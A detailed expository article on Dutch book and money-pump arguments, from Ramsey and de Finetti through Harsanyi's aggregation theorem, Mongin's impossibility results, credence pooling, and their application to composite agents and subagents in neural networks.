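# Dutch book and money-pump arguments for agents made of subagents

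## How a sure loss became a test of rationality, 1926 to 1955

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one as fair but that together lose it money whatever happens. A money pump is a series of trades, each in line with the agent's preferences, that leaves the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers, economists and statisticians use Dutch books to argue that a rational agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and money pumps to argue that its preferences obey expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, calls the betting arguments the most famous justification for the claim about belief.

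In this literature, an agent is anything that has beliefs and preferences and acts on them, such as a person, a firm, a committee or a computer program with several components. Firms, committees and such programs may have parts with beliefs or preferences of their own, called subagents. A composite agent is one whose choices or stated beliefs combine those of its subagents. The early arguments assumed that an agent has one set of beliefs and one set of preferences. Whether they carry over to composite agents depends on what a sure loss is evidence of, which philosophers still dispute even for a single person.

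### Credences and the Dutch book theorem

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and betting gives the number a practical meaning. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. An agent with credence 0.3 in rain treats $0.30 as the fair price of a ticket on rain, and will buy or sell at that price. The other trader is conventionally called the bookie, an imaginary figure who uses the agent's prices to decide which tickets to buy from it and which to sell to it.

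The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey brought this picture into the theory of belief in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He wrote that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability "could have a book made against him by a cunning bettor". Ramsey mentioned the point only in passing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* attributes much later confusion to that brevity. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the idea independently. In *La prévision* (1937), he identified credences with betting prices and called them coherent if no Dutch book exists against them. Today "coherent" usually describes credences that obey the probability axioms, and the term also applies to preferences that obey the axioms of expected utility.

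The probability axioms require that no event has a probability below 0 and that an event certain to happen has probability 1. They also require that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The Dutch book theorem is that if an agent's betting prices break any of these axioms, there is a set of bets at those prices on which the agent loses in every case.

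The proof takes the axioms one at a time. An agent that prices a ticket at −0.10 will pay the bookie 0.10 to take it, and will owe the bookie another 1 if the event happens. If an event is sure to happen and the agent prices it at 0.90, the agent will sell a ticket on it for 0.90 and then have to pay out 1. If its price is 1.10, it will pay 1.10 for a ticket that returns only 1. For the addition rule, suppose A and B exclude each other, and the agent prices A at 0.30, B at 0.40 and "A or B" at 0.60. The bookie sells the agent tickets on A and B for a total of 0.70 and buys a ticket on "A or B" from it for 0.60. The agent must pay out on the third ticket whatever it collects on the first two, so it loses 0.10. If the agent instead prices "A or B" above the sum of its prices for A and B, the bookie reverses every trade.

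Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, give the simplest case. An agent has credence 0.75 that a coin will land heads and credence 0.75 that it will land tails. A bookie sells it a ticket on each outcome for 0.75, and each ticket pays 1 if it wins. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent is certain to lose 0.50. The agent might try to avoid the loss by dividing each credence by their total, 1.50, and posting the resulting prices of 0.50 and 0.50. Zollman and Dorst argue that if the agent does this only when a bookie is around, it avoids the test without fixing the defect, but if it does this whenever it acts, its real credences are 0.50 and 0.50, and the 0.75s are a step in a private calculation.

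The theorem alone would be a poor reason to obey the axioms, because agents who obey them might also be open to a sure loss. In 1955, Kemeny and Lehman separately proved the converse, that if an agent's prices obey the probability axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) derives both results from one geometrical picture that goes back to de Finetti. The agent's prices for n events form a point c in n-dimensional space. Each way the world might turn out is also a point, w, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every one that does not. A book of bets is a list of stakes S, positive for the tickets the agent buys and negative for those it sells. The agent pays S · c (each stake times its price, added up) and collects S · w, so its net gain in world w is S · (w − c).

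Prices obey the probability axioms exactly when c is an average of the worlds weighted by their probabilities. These averages form a convex set, which means the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. If c lies outside the set, let c* be the point in the set nearest to c, and let the stakes be S = c − c*. Because c* is the nearest point, S · w is at most S · c* in every world, while S · c exceeds S · c* by the squared distance between c and c*. The book's price is therefore higher than its payoff in every world, which proves the Dutch book theorem. In the coin case, the worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the convex set is the line segment between them, and the prices (0.75, 0.75) lie off it. The nearest point is (0.5, 0.5), so the stakes are 0.25 on each ticket, a quarter of those in the book with both full tickets.

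For the converse, suppose c lies inside the set. Then c is a weighted average of the worlds, so the average of S · (w − c) with the same weights is S · (c − c), which is zero whatever the stakes. Numbers that average to zero cannot all be negative, so no book loses in every world. The result in the 2013 post is slightly stronger, that no book can risk a loss in one world without the chance of a gain in another. This needs an extra assumption, because an agent that is certain of heads when tails is possible will pay 1 for a heads ticket, which can lose but never win.

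Both proofs add up the prices of separate bets, so they rely on what *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* calls the package principle, that an agent who should pay x for one bet and y for another should pay x + y for both. This can fail with ordinary money. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person has four dollars and needs two for the bus. He might be willing to stake two dollars on either of two bets, but he will not stake all four and risk walking home. The usual remedy is to measure payoffs by how much the agent values them, which presupposes a theory of preference.

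### Preferences and the expected-utility axioms

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, builds such a theory from a single relation, "at least as preferred as". An agent prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y but not Y at least as high as X. It is indifferent between them if it ranks each at least as high as the other. If it ranks neither at least as high as the other, it has a preferential gap between them. Preferences with any such gap are incomplete.

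Gaps and indifference look alike from outside because the agent has no preference in either case, but making one option slightly worse tells them apart. A souring of an option A, written A−, is A made slightly worse in something the agent cares about, such as A with a dollar less. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and an orange will take the orange as soon as the apple costs a penny, whereas someone with a gap between them may still have no preference, because they never regarded the two as exactly equal.

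Options can also be risky. A prospect is an option described by the probability of each of its possible outcomes. Expected utility theory rests on four axioms about how an agent ranks prospects. The examples below of violations of these axioms are Gustafsson's.

| Axiom | Condition | Preferences that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the agent ranks at least one at least as high as the other. | You can rank neither an apple nor an orange as high as the other. |
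| Transitivity | If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z. | You cannot taste one extra lump of sugar in coffee, so you are indifferent between one lump and two and between two and three, yet you prefer three to one. |
| Independence | If the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the chance goes to the same third prospect. | You prefer $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. |
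| Continuity | If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and Y to some other such lottery. | You prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would accept no risk of death, however small, for the second bar. |

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved what follows from axioms of this kind. In the modern version, if an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u that gives each outcome o a number, its utility, such that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when

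Σ p_X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X. Each side is an average of utilities weighted by probability, which is what "expected utility" means. The theorem has no trade in it, no price and no opponent. If an agent breaks an axiom, no such function describes its preferences, and the theorem is silent on whether this will cost the agent anything, a limit that matters whenever someone cites it to show that an artificial agent must maximise expected utility or lose out. To show that a violation is a fault takes a further argument.

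### The money pump of 1955

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, gave a sure-loss argument for transitivity, which they said was inspired by Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In their example, Mr. S. can have one of three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate professor, and associate to assistant, because in each case the higher rank is worth more to him than the extra $500. But he prefers assistant to full professor, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank. He has a sensible reason for each preference, but together the three preferences form a cycle.

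Davidson and colleagues first point out that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally among the three jobs. A rational person chooses an option only if they prefer no other available option to it, but for each job, Mr. S. prefers one of the others. The head of the department then sets out to exploit his preferences.

1. The head observes that Mr. S. prefers the associate professorship to the assistant one, and offers it for a small consideration. Mr. S. pays $25.
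2. The head observes that he prefers the full professorship to the associate one. Mr. S. pays another $25 and starts to walk away.
3. The head calls him back. Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full one, and the head can arrange that too, provided...

The original scene ends there. If Mr. S. pays a third time, he is back to the assistant professorship he began with and is $75 poorer, and he has no reason, given his preferences, to refuse another round. In Gustafsson's retelling, the head is a dean with three contracts. The victim starts with the full professorship and pays $20 for each of three swaps, first to assistant, then to associate, then back to full. The victim ends up with the same contract as before, and the dean is $60 richer. Edwards, Lindman and Phillips introduced the name "money pump" in 1965, ten years after the original.

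The story works only if Mr. S. is willing to give up something for what he prefers. Gustafsson explicitly requires that if an agent prefers X to Y, there is some souring X− that it still prefers to Y. Without this requirement, an agent could have circular preferences and avoid a loss by refusing to give up anything. What the agent gives up does not have to be money, as long as the agent cares about it.

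The preferences must also stay the same throughout. Davidson and colleagues anticipate the objection that Mr. S. might rank the jobs one way on Monday and another on Tuesday. They agree that if he changed his mind about the full and assistant professorships after the first two choices, he need not have been irrational at any point. They therefore prefer to treat a preference as a lasting disposition, with particular choices as evidence for it. They add that firms, families and countries can have such dispositions, as well as individuals, and announce that the third paper of their planned series will study how to get from the preferences of a group's members to a preference pattern for the group.

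They also used a series of trades against intransitive indifference. Suppose a man sees no difference in value between neighbours in a long row of options but thinks the first better than the last. He will exchange the first for the second, the second for the third and so on in equal swaps, until he holds the last, which he considers worse than what he started with. They offered no such argument against preferential gaps. They considered whether it makes sense to ask if the *Venus de Milo* is better than *Don Giovanni*, and replied that their axioms apply only to sets of options that the agent can compare.

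If Mr. S. considers each offer on its own, his preferences require him to accept every one, which makes this a forcing money pump. In a non-forcing money pump, the agent's preferences permit every step but do not require all of them, so the agent may refuse and the exploiter cannot count on a profit. An agent is unexploitable if it is vulnerable to neither a Dutch book nor a forcing money pump. Unlike Mr. S., an agent who foresaw the whole series of offers would escape this pump, but Gustafsson describes others that such an agent would not escape.

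### Why a merely possible loss counts as a fault

Hardly anyone will ever meet a bookie or a department head like the ones in these arguments. On the practical reading, incoherence is a problem because it lets others exploit the agent. The agent's credences make some bets acceptable, and a clever bettor can combine those bets into a guaranteed profit, so the agent ought to change its credences.

This reading is weak. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, recalls the standard complaint that there are no clever bookies who know a person's credences and can force that person to bet. An agent who was merely offered the bets could decline them. Incoherent prices would be unwise in a game where the agent must post prices and take whatever bets an opponent picks. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, this may show little about belief. Someone who has no idea whether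 a mathematical claim is true may do better to post a price of 0 or 1, even though a credence near 0.5 seems more reasonable.

The agent with credences of 0.75 in heads and in tails will also sell both tickets at 0.75 each, so a trader who buys the pair for 1.50 gives it a certain profit of 0.50. The philosopher Alan Hájek called the parallel argument, that one ought to be incoherent, the "Czech book". He answered it by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 will then also sell both tickets at 0.75 each and make the same profit, so incoherence is not needed for the profit but still exposes the agent to the loss.

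On the diagnostic reading, the sure loss matters because it shows that the agent values the same thing in two ways, whether or not anyone exploits this. The agent who priced A at 0.30, B at 0.40 and "A or B" at 0.60 was willing to pay 0.70 for a pair of tickets and to sell for 0.60 a single ticket that pays the same in every case. Ramsey objected that such a person's choices would depend on the form in which the options were offered, which he called absurd. The philosopher Brad Armendt later called this "divided-mind" inconsistency. Mr. S. is also inconsistent in this way, since he ranks the full professorship below the assistant one when he compares them directly, but above it when he compares each with the associate professorship. Refusing to trade would save his $75 but would not resolve the conflict in his preferences.

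Gustafsson defends money pumps in the same spirit, without claiming that circular preferences are likely to harm anyone. He assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free, and that if a combination of preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, the combination is irrational in all of them. Whether someone is rational should not depend on whom they happen to meet. Similarly, a person who holds two contradictory beliefs is irrational even if no question ever brings the two together.

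The diagnostic reading also has problems. Some violations involve no double valuation. A person who has not heard that Fermat's Last Theorem was proved, and is only 90 per cent confident in it, gives a necessary truth less than full credence but need not be valuing anything in two ways. For the addition rule, the two tickets and the single ticket are "the same thing" only if the package principle holds. Christensen wanted to locate the fault in the beliefs alone. In his view, a credence of 2/3 makes a bet at two to one fair, other things being equal, whether or not the believer wants to bet, and something would be wrong with a creature that had no preferences but thought P more likely than "P or Q". He did not present this as a conclusive proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that credences make a bet fair only in combination with preferences over its payoffs, so the loss shows a fault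 in the combination.

That reply seems right, and it limits the conclusion to agents that value bets by their credences and value packages of bets by adding up the values of the parts. For these agents, a Dutch book reveals a defect in how their credences and their valuation of options combine, and the defect exists whether or not anyone exploits it.

### What the bookie may know and what counts as losing

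A bookie who has seen a coin land heads is sure to profit by buying tickets that pay 1 on heads, at any price below 1, from an agent who has not seen the result. The agent's loss does not show that its credences are irrational. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, and that the exploiter use no information about what will happen that the agent lacks.

Zollman and Dorst think the usual formula, that the bookie should know no more than the agent, needs two adjustments. Suppose the agent is staring at a coin that shows heads but has not changed its credence. Strictly speaking, it does not know how the coin landed, but it would be odd to forbid the bookie to look. So the two must share the same evidence, whether or not the agent has used it. They must also share limits on computation. If the agent cannot solve some class of hard mathematical problems,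 a bookie who can solve them proves nothing by winning. The test is whether the loss is knowable from the agent's own position. This makes the Fermat case less troubling, since a bookie who wins only because he has the proof is using something the agent lacks.

Losing money is also different from missing a gain. An agent who turns down a heads ticket and a tails ticket at 0.40 each misses a certain gain of 0.20 but has as much money as before. An agent who pays 1.50 for the pair ends up 0.50 worse off than if it had bought nothing. Both agents followed a dominated plan, meaning one that the agent itself ranks below another plan available from the start, but only the second was exploited.

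Gustafsson shows why the arguments need to distinguish a sure loss from a forgone sure gain. In his example, an agent receives an endless series of offers, each of which adds to the money it has already received. The agent may stop after any offer and keep its gains, but if it accepts them all, it must return everything and pay a little extra. Wherever it stops, accepting one more offer would have been a certain gain. An agent that prefers more money to less therefore cannot avoid forgoing a sure benefit, and if that were a mark of irrationality, this ordinary preference would be irrational. So he counts only the case in which the agent ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

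## Combining several agents into one coherent agent, from 1955

A group can have circular preferences like those of Mr. S. even when each member's preferences are coherent. Suppose three people vote by majority on the same three jobs. One ranks them full, associate, assistant; another ranks them associate, assistant, full; and the third ranks them assistant, full, associate. Two of the three prefer full to associate professor, two prefer associate to assistant, and two prefer assistant to full. A trader could pump this committee as the head of department pumped Mr. S.

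The committee could avoid the cycle by letting one member decide everything, but it would then ignore what the others want. Economists therefore ask whether a group can be coherent and also obey the Pareto principle. The weak form of this principle requires the group to prefer X to Y whenever every member does. Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent between X and Y whenever every member is. The strong form includes Pareto indifference and also requires the group to prefer X to Y whenever at least one member does and the others rank X at least as high as Y.

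### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, showed what such a group must look like if everyone agrees on the probabilities. His theorem has three conditions. Each member's preferences over lotteries obey the expected-utility axioms, the group's preferences obey them too, and the group satisfies Pareto indifference. The group's utility function u must then have the form

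u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where u₁ to uₙ are the members' utility functions, a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights and b is a constant. Mongin (1994) calls this one of the most fascinating results of early social choice theory. Pareto indifference alone allows a weight to be zero or negative. As Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, explains, stronger versions of the condition rule out negative weights, or make every weight positive.

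The theorem can be proved by considering the list of expected utilities that each lottery gives the members. If two lotteries have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be indifferent too. The group's valuation of a lottery can therefore depend only on its list. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility for the toss is the average of its expected utilities for the two lotteries, weighted by the coin's odds. The same is true of the group, because it also maximises expected utility. For this to hold at any odds, the group's valuation can only be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant.

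Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use the example of dividing a cake between two people. Alice's utility is 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for all of it, and Bob's is the same for his share. A group that gives each of them a weight of 0.5 values an even split at 20 and giving either person the whole cake at 15, so it splits the cake. If Alice's weight rises to 0.7 and Bob's falls to 0.3, an even split is still worth 20 but giving Alice the whole cake is worth 21, so she gets all of it.

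Suppose the group instead cares only about whoever does worse. A coin toss for the whole cake gives Alice and Bob an expected utility of 15 each, but one of them always ends up with nothing, so the group values the toss at 0. It would rather give each of them a sliver worth 5. The group is coherent, but it chooses an option that both its members consider worse than the toss.

The weights mean little without fixed units of utility, because doubling all of Alice's utilities doubles her influence on the sum without changing her preferences. Harsanyi regarded his theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism, which Dietrich notes has been controversial ever since, partly because these utilities may not measure a person's well-being. That dispute does not affect the claim about coherence. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend the result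 to members and groups with preferential gaps, which a group may have if, for example, any member can veto a change. They represent incomplete preferences by sets of utility functions, which the group combines using a set of rules that generalise the weighted sum.

### When the members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's lotteries have known probabilities. Suppose instead that nobody has seen the cake yet, which is either red or green, and that Alice has credence 0.8 that it is red while Bob has credence 0.2. Neither cares about the colour, but a bookie could make a sure profit by betting with each of them separately.

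If the group still respects all unanimous indifference, the argument above carries over, and the group must value each option at a weighted sum of its expected values to Alice and Bob, each calculated with their own credences. With weights of 0.5 each, "Alice gets the cake if it is red, and otherwise nobody does" is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 30 = 12 to the group, and the same prize on green is worth 3. The group therefore acts as if red had probability 0.8 when the prize goes to Alice. When the prize goes to Bob, it is worth 3 on red and 12 on green, so the group acts as if red had probability 0.2. An expected-utility maximiser that cares only about who gets cake would need a single credence in red for both prizes.

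The conflict disappears if Alice and Bob have the same credences, or if they have the same utilities and the group averages their credences. Otherwise one of the weights must be zero, which makes the other person a dictator. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) proved more generally that only dictatorial rules satisfy the weak Pareto principle if the members' credences or utilities are sufficiently independent, which means roughly that no member's function is a weighted combination of the others'. Under the same condition, no rule satisfies the strong principle, because a dictator's indifference would override everyone else's preferences. Mongin notes that other solutions may exist when the condition fails.

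Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, had reached a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They assumed that the group's credences depend only on the members' credences and its utilities only on the members' utilities. They also required the group to adopt any belief its members share and never to choose an option if another would be better for some members and worse for none. Only procedures that take the group's credences from a single member meet all these conditions. Mongin's theorem does not assume that beliefs and values are combined separately, so dropping that assumption does not avoid the impossibility.

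### Agreement for contradictory reasons

The group must therefore give up either some coherence or some respect for unanimous preferences. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argued that the Pareto principle is at fault. He imagined a poor country considering a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect trade and new techniques to replace a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect it to add only a little convenience, without disturbing a way of life they value. Everyone prefers the bridge, but each camp's reason depends on a prediction that the other camp rejects.

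Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. He thinks a group should have reasons for its preferences and can get them only from its members' reasons. When the members' reasons contradict each other, the group need not prefer the bridge just because every member does.

Dietrich gives a similar case, adapted from a story by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler. Two gentlemen are deciding whether to fight a duel, and both value not fighting at 0. The first has utility 1 for winning and −5 for losing, and is 85 per cent sure that he would win, so his expected utility from fighting is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10. The second has utility 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and is 85 per cent sure that he himself would win, so his expected utility is 0.85. Both want to fight. But if the group averages their utilities, a win for the first man is worth 0.5 and a win for the second −2. If it also averages their credences, each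 man has an even chance of winning, and fighting is worth −0.75.

In 2004, Gilboa and colleagues showed that coherence becomes possible again if the group only has to respect unanimous preferences between options whose relevant probabilities everyone agrees on. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its credence is a weighted average of their credences, as in the duel.

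Some economists reject Mongin's objection. A person's preferences reveal their credences only if we assume that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state of the world in which it occurs. Dietrich describes a strongly behaviourist response, which is to drop talk of beliefs altogether. There would then be no contradictory reasons to find, and the full Pareto principle would stand. That seems a lot to give up when a group's members can explain themselves, since Mongin's two camps could tell each other why they want the bridge.

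### A policy that settles the members' bets

Critch and Russell keep the Pareto principle. They consider an agent, such as a robot, that acts for several principals, the people or organisations who agree on its policy before it starts. The policy specifies what the agent will do after every possible series of observations. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, judged by each principal's own beliefs.

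They prove that under such a policy the robot always picks the action a that maximises

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o, a].

Here o is what the robot has observed so far, and w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁(o) is the probability the first principal assigned in advance to those observations, given the robot's earlier actions. E₁[U₁ | o, a] is the first principal's expected utility under that principal's own beliefs, updated on o. P₂(o) and E₂[U₂ | o, a] are the same quantities for the second principal.

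Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red. Alice gave this probability 0.8, so her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Bob gave it 0.2, so his becomes 0.1. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1, which makes them 0.8 and 0.2. Giving Alice the whole cake is now worth 0.8 × 30 = 24, splitting it is worth 20 and giving it all to Bob is worth 6, so Alice gets the cake. If the cake is green, Bob gets it. Before they see the cake, each expects 0.8 × 30 = 24, which is better than the 20 from agreeing to split it. In Critch and Russell's version, with credences of 0.9 and 0.1, each expects 27.

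No fixed weights can produce this result. If Alice's share of the weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. If her share is below one third, Bob always gets everything, and if it is above two thirds, Alice does. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between two divisions, but even if it breaks the tie by colour, either Alice or Bob expects no more than 20.

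The weights shift because the principals choose between whole policies. The robot can pick a policy at random at the outset, so the possible pairs of expected utilities form a convex set. A Pareto-optimal pair lies on the outer edge of this set, so it maximizes some weighted sum w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]. Alice's expected utility for a policy is an average over what the robot might see, in which each observation counts in proportion to the probability she gave it. If the principals share all their beliefs, they give each observation the same probability, so the weights keep their original ratio and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

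The robot is still an expected-utility maximiser in one sense. Its policy is the best one for a problem in which a coin weighted by w₁ and w₂ has settled whether the world works as Alice believes or as Bob believes, and only the utility of the person whose beliefs are correct counts. The weights change by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating credences on evidence. In the cake example, one can also describe the robot as having credence 0.5 in red and a utility function that depends on the colour. Alice's utility counts four times as much as Bob's if the cake is red, and a quarter as much if it is green. These preferences satisfy the axioms as long as the description of an outcome includes the colour, and the robot never prefers to abandon the plan it started with.

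But no single utility function over shares of cake describes the robot's behaviour. Someone who saw the robot handle only a red cake would conclude that it works mainly for Alice, and would wrongly predict what it does with a green one. Mongin's theorem does not conflict with Critch and Russell's, because it excludes utilities that depend on the state of the world in this way.

The unanimity that makes this policy attractive is spurious in Mongin's sense. Whatever the colour, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, and no probability of red would make both expect more than the 20 they get from splitting. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed in 2014 that a group should respect a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify it, and this bet fails that test. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's credences and still disagree. They also note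 that the principals must be willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled, which Bob has little reason to do once he has seen that the cake is red.

### Pooling credences

A group that wants one set of credences for every purpose has to combine those of its members. The two standard methods are linear and logarithmic pooling. Give member i a weight βᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The group's probability for outcome o is then

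- under linear pooling, P(o) = Σ βᵢPᵢ(o), the weighted average;
- under logarithmic pooling, P(o) = (1/Z) Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ, where the members' probabilities are raised to the power of their weights and multiplied, and Z rescales the results to add up to 1.

If two equally weighted members have credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in rain, the linear pool is 0.7 and the logarithmic pool is 0.75. Under logarithmic pooling, if any member with positive weight gives an outcome probability 0, the group must too.

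Both methods turn coherent members into a coherent group if they combine whole distributions, but logarithmic pooling can fail if the group pools each event separately. Suppose one member gives three exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the group uses logarithmic pooling on each outcome as a separate yes-or-no question, it gets 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. These add up to only 0.9, so a bookie can buy a ticket on each outcome from the group for a total of 0.9 and collect 1 whichever outcome happens. Linear pooling gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 whether the group pools the outcomes separately or together. Researchers have since measured incoherence in forecasts assembled from separate answers.

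Linear pooling instead has trouble with new evidence. In Dietrich's duel, the second man could win either because he is stronger or because he has a better weapon. The averaged credences are 0.5 that the first man is stronger, 0.1 that the second is stronger and 0.4 that the second has the better weapon. Everyone then learns that the second man does not have a better weapon. By Bayes' rule, the group's credences in the first two possibilities should become 0.83 and 0.17, which makes fighting worth about 0.08. But if the two men update their own credences and the group averages them again, the results are 0.72 and 0.28, and fighting is worth −0.19. So the group had reason to plan to fight if there was no better weapon, but refuses when it learns there is none. Dietrich points out that such a group is open to a Dutch book with bets spread over time.

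With logarithmic pooling, the group reaches 0.80 and 0.20 whether it pools before or after the news, and fighting is worth 0.01. Dietrich proves that when there are at least three states of the world, only one kind of rule meets three conditions. The group's preferences must stay in line with Bayes' rule as everyone learns, vary continuously with the members' preferences, and respect unanimous indifference among members who share all their beliefs. This kind of rule takes a weighted sum of the members' utilities and pools their credences logarithmically. It still overrides the two men's wish to fight before the news arrives.

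Neither method can recover information that the members have not shared. Mongin describes an urn with few white balls, from which two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Someone who has drawn white gives probability 0.1 to the total number of white balls drawn being even, since that requires the other person to have drawn white too. If both people report 0.1, either method also gives 0.1. But an observer who knows the set-up can infer from the two reports that both balls were white, so the total is certainly even.

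### When every subagent gains from the pool

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) applies pooling to subagents inside a neural network. It treats each subagent i as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, such as the next word of a text, that represents both what the subagent expects and what it wants. The subagent's utility for outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), so it prefers outcomes it considers more probable. The paper uses this utility because training pushes language models to give high probability to the text they are shown. Averaging the subagents' utilities and converting the result back into probabilities gives the logarithmic pool.

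Lee and colleagues then ask whether each subagent does better under the group's distribution P than under its own. They define the welfare gap of subagent i as

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o).

A group is unanimously compositional if no member's gap is negative, and strictly so if every gap is positive.

Linear pooling cannot make one member better off without making another worse off. A linear pool amounts to choosing a member at random and letting it decide alone. A mixture of different distributions is more spread out than its parts on average, so the weighted sum of the members' gains and losses is always negative.

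Logarithmic pooling also fails if there are only two outcomes. When member i gives one of them probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the gap is (x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)). A member who gives it 0.9 gains only if the pool gives it more than 0.9, but the pool's probability always lies between the members' probabilities. So if the other member gives it 0.6, the first member loses.

With three or more outcomes, some groups succeed. Lee and colleagues construct a group whose members all consider one shared outcome very likely, while each gives a modest probability to a private outcome that the others nearly rule out. The table shows a worked example with two equally weighted members.

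| Distribution | Shared outcome | Member 1's private outcome | Member 2's private outcome | Member 1's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | −0.33 |
| Member 2 | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | −0.79 |
| Linear pool | 0.899 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | −0.56 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | −0.20 |

Under the logarithmic pool, member 1's expected utility rises from −0.33 to −0.20, and by symmetry member 2's does too. In other groups, no choice of weights lets every member gain. One example is the pair above with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), where each member gains only if the group gives that member's favourite outcome a probability above 0.8.

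The gains in the table depend on the choice of utility. A subagent's expected utility is highest when its most probable outcome is certain, so it prefers that certainty even to its own distribution. Both members gain because the pool is more confident in the shared outcome than either of them is. If the distributions are forecasts, the pool may just be overconfident.

We can also infer little about the subagents from the combined agent's distribution. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability is the logarithmic pool of any number of different subagents, from two upward. They do not claim that these subagents correspond to identifiable circuits or personas in a trained model. A subagent can also gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses.

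## Sure losses across time and between people, from 1973

When Alice and Bob disagree about the colour of a cake, a bookie can make a guaranteed profit by betting with each of them. A bookie may be able to do the same with one person whose credence changes from one day to the next. Philosophers have used such sure losses over time to argue for rules about how credences should change. These arguments matter for composite agents because whatever makes a person at two different times count as one bettor might also make two subagents count as one.

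### The Dutch book for conditionalization

An agent's conditional credence in H given E, written P(H | E), is its credence in "H and E" divided by its credence in E. Conditionalization is the rule that an agent who learns E, and nothing else, should adopt its old P(H | E) as its new credence in H. David Lewis constructed a Dutch book against agents who plan to update in any other way. In *Why conditionalize?*, Lewis recalls writing it as a course handout in 1972, believing the argument was already well known. Paul Teller reported the argument in print in 1973.

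*Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, by Easwaran and Stern, gives an example. In 2018, someone has credence 0.4 that NASA will launch its Perseverance rover and 0.3 that the rover will land safely on Mars. It cannot land without launching, so P(landing | launch) is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Suppose this person plans to have credence of only 0.5 in a landing once the rover has launched. The bookie makes three bets in advance and a fourth only if there is a launch. The table shows what the person gains or loses when the third bet is sized to make the total loss the same in every outcome.

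| Bet | No launch | Launch, no landing | Launch and landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket paying 1 on landing, for 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.70 |
| Sells a ticket paying 0.75 on launch, for 0.30 | +0.30 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Buys a ticket paying 0.25 on launch, for 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| After a launch, sells a ticket paying 1 on landing, for 0.50 | no bet | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

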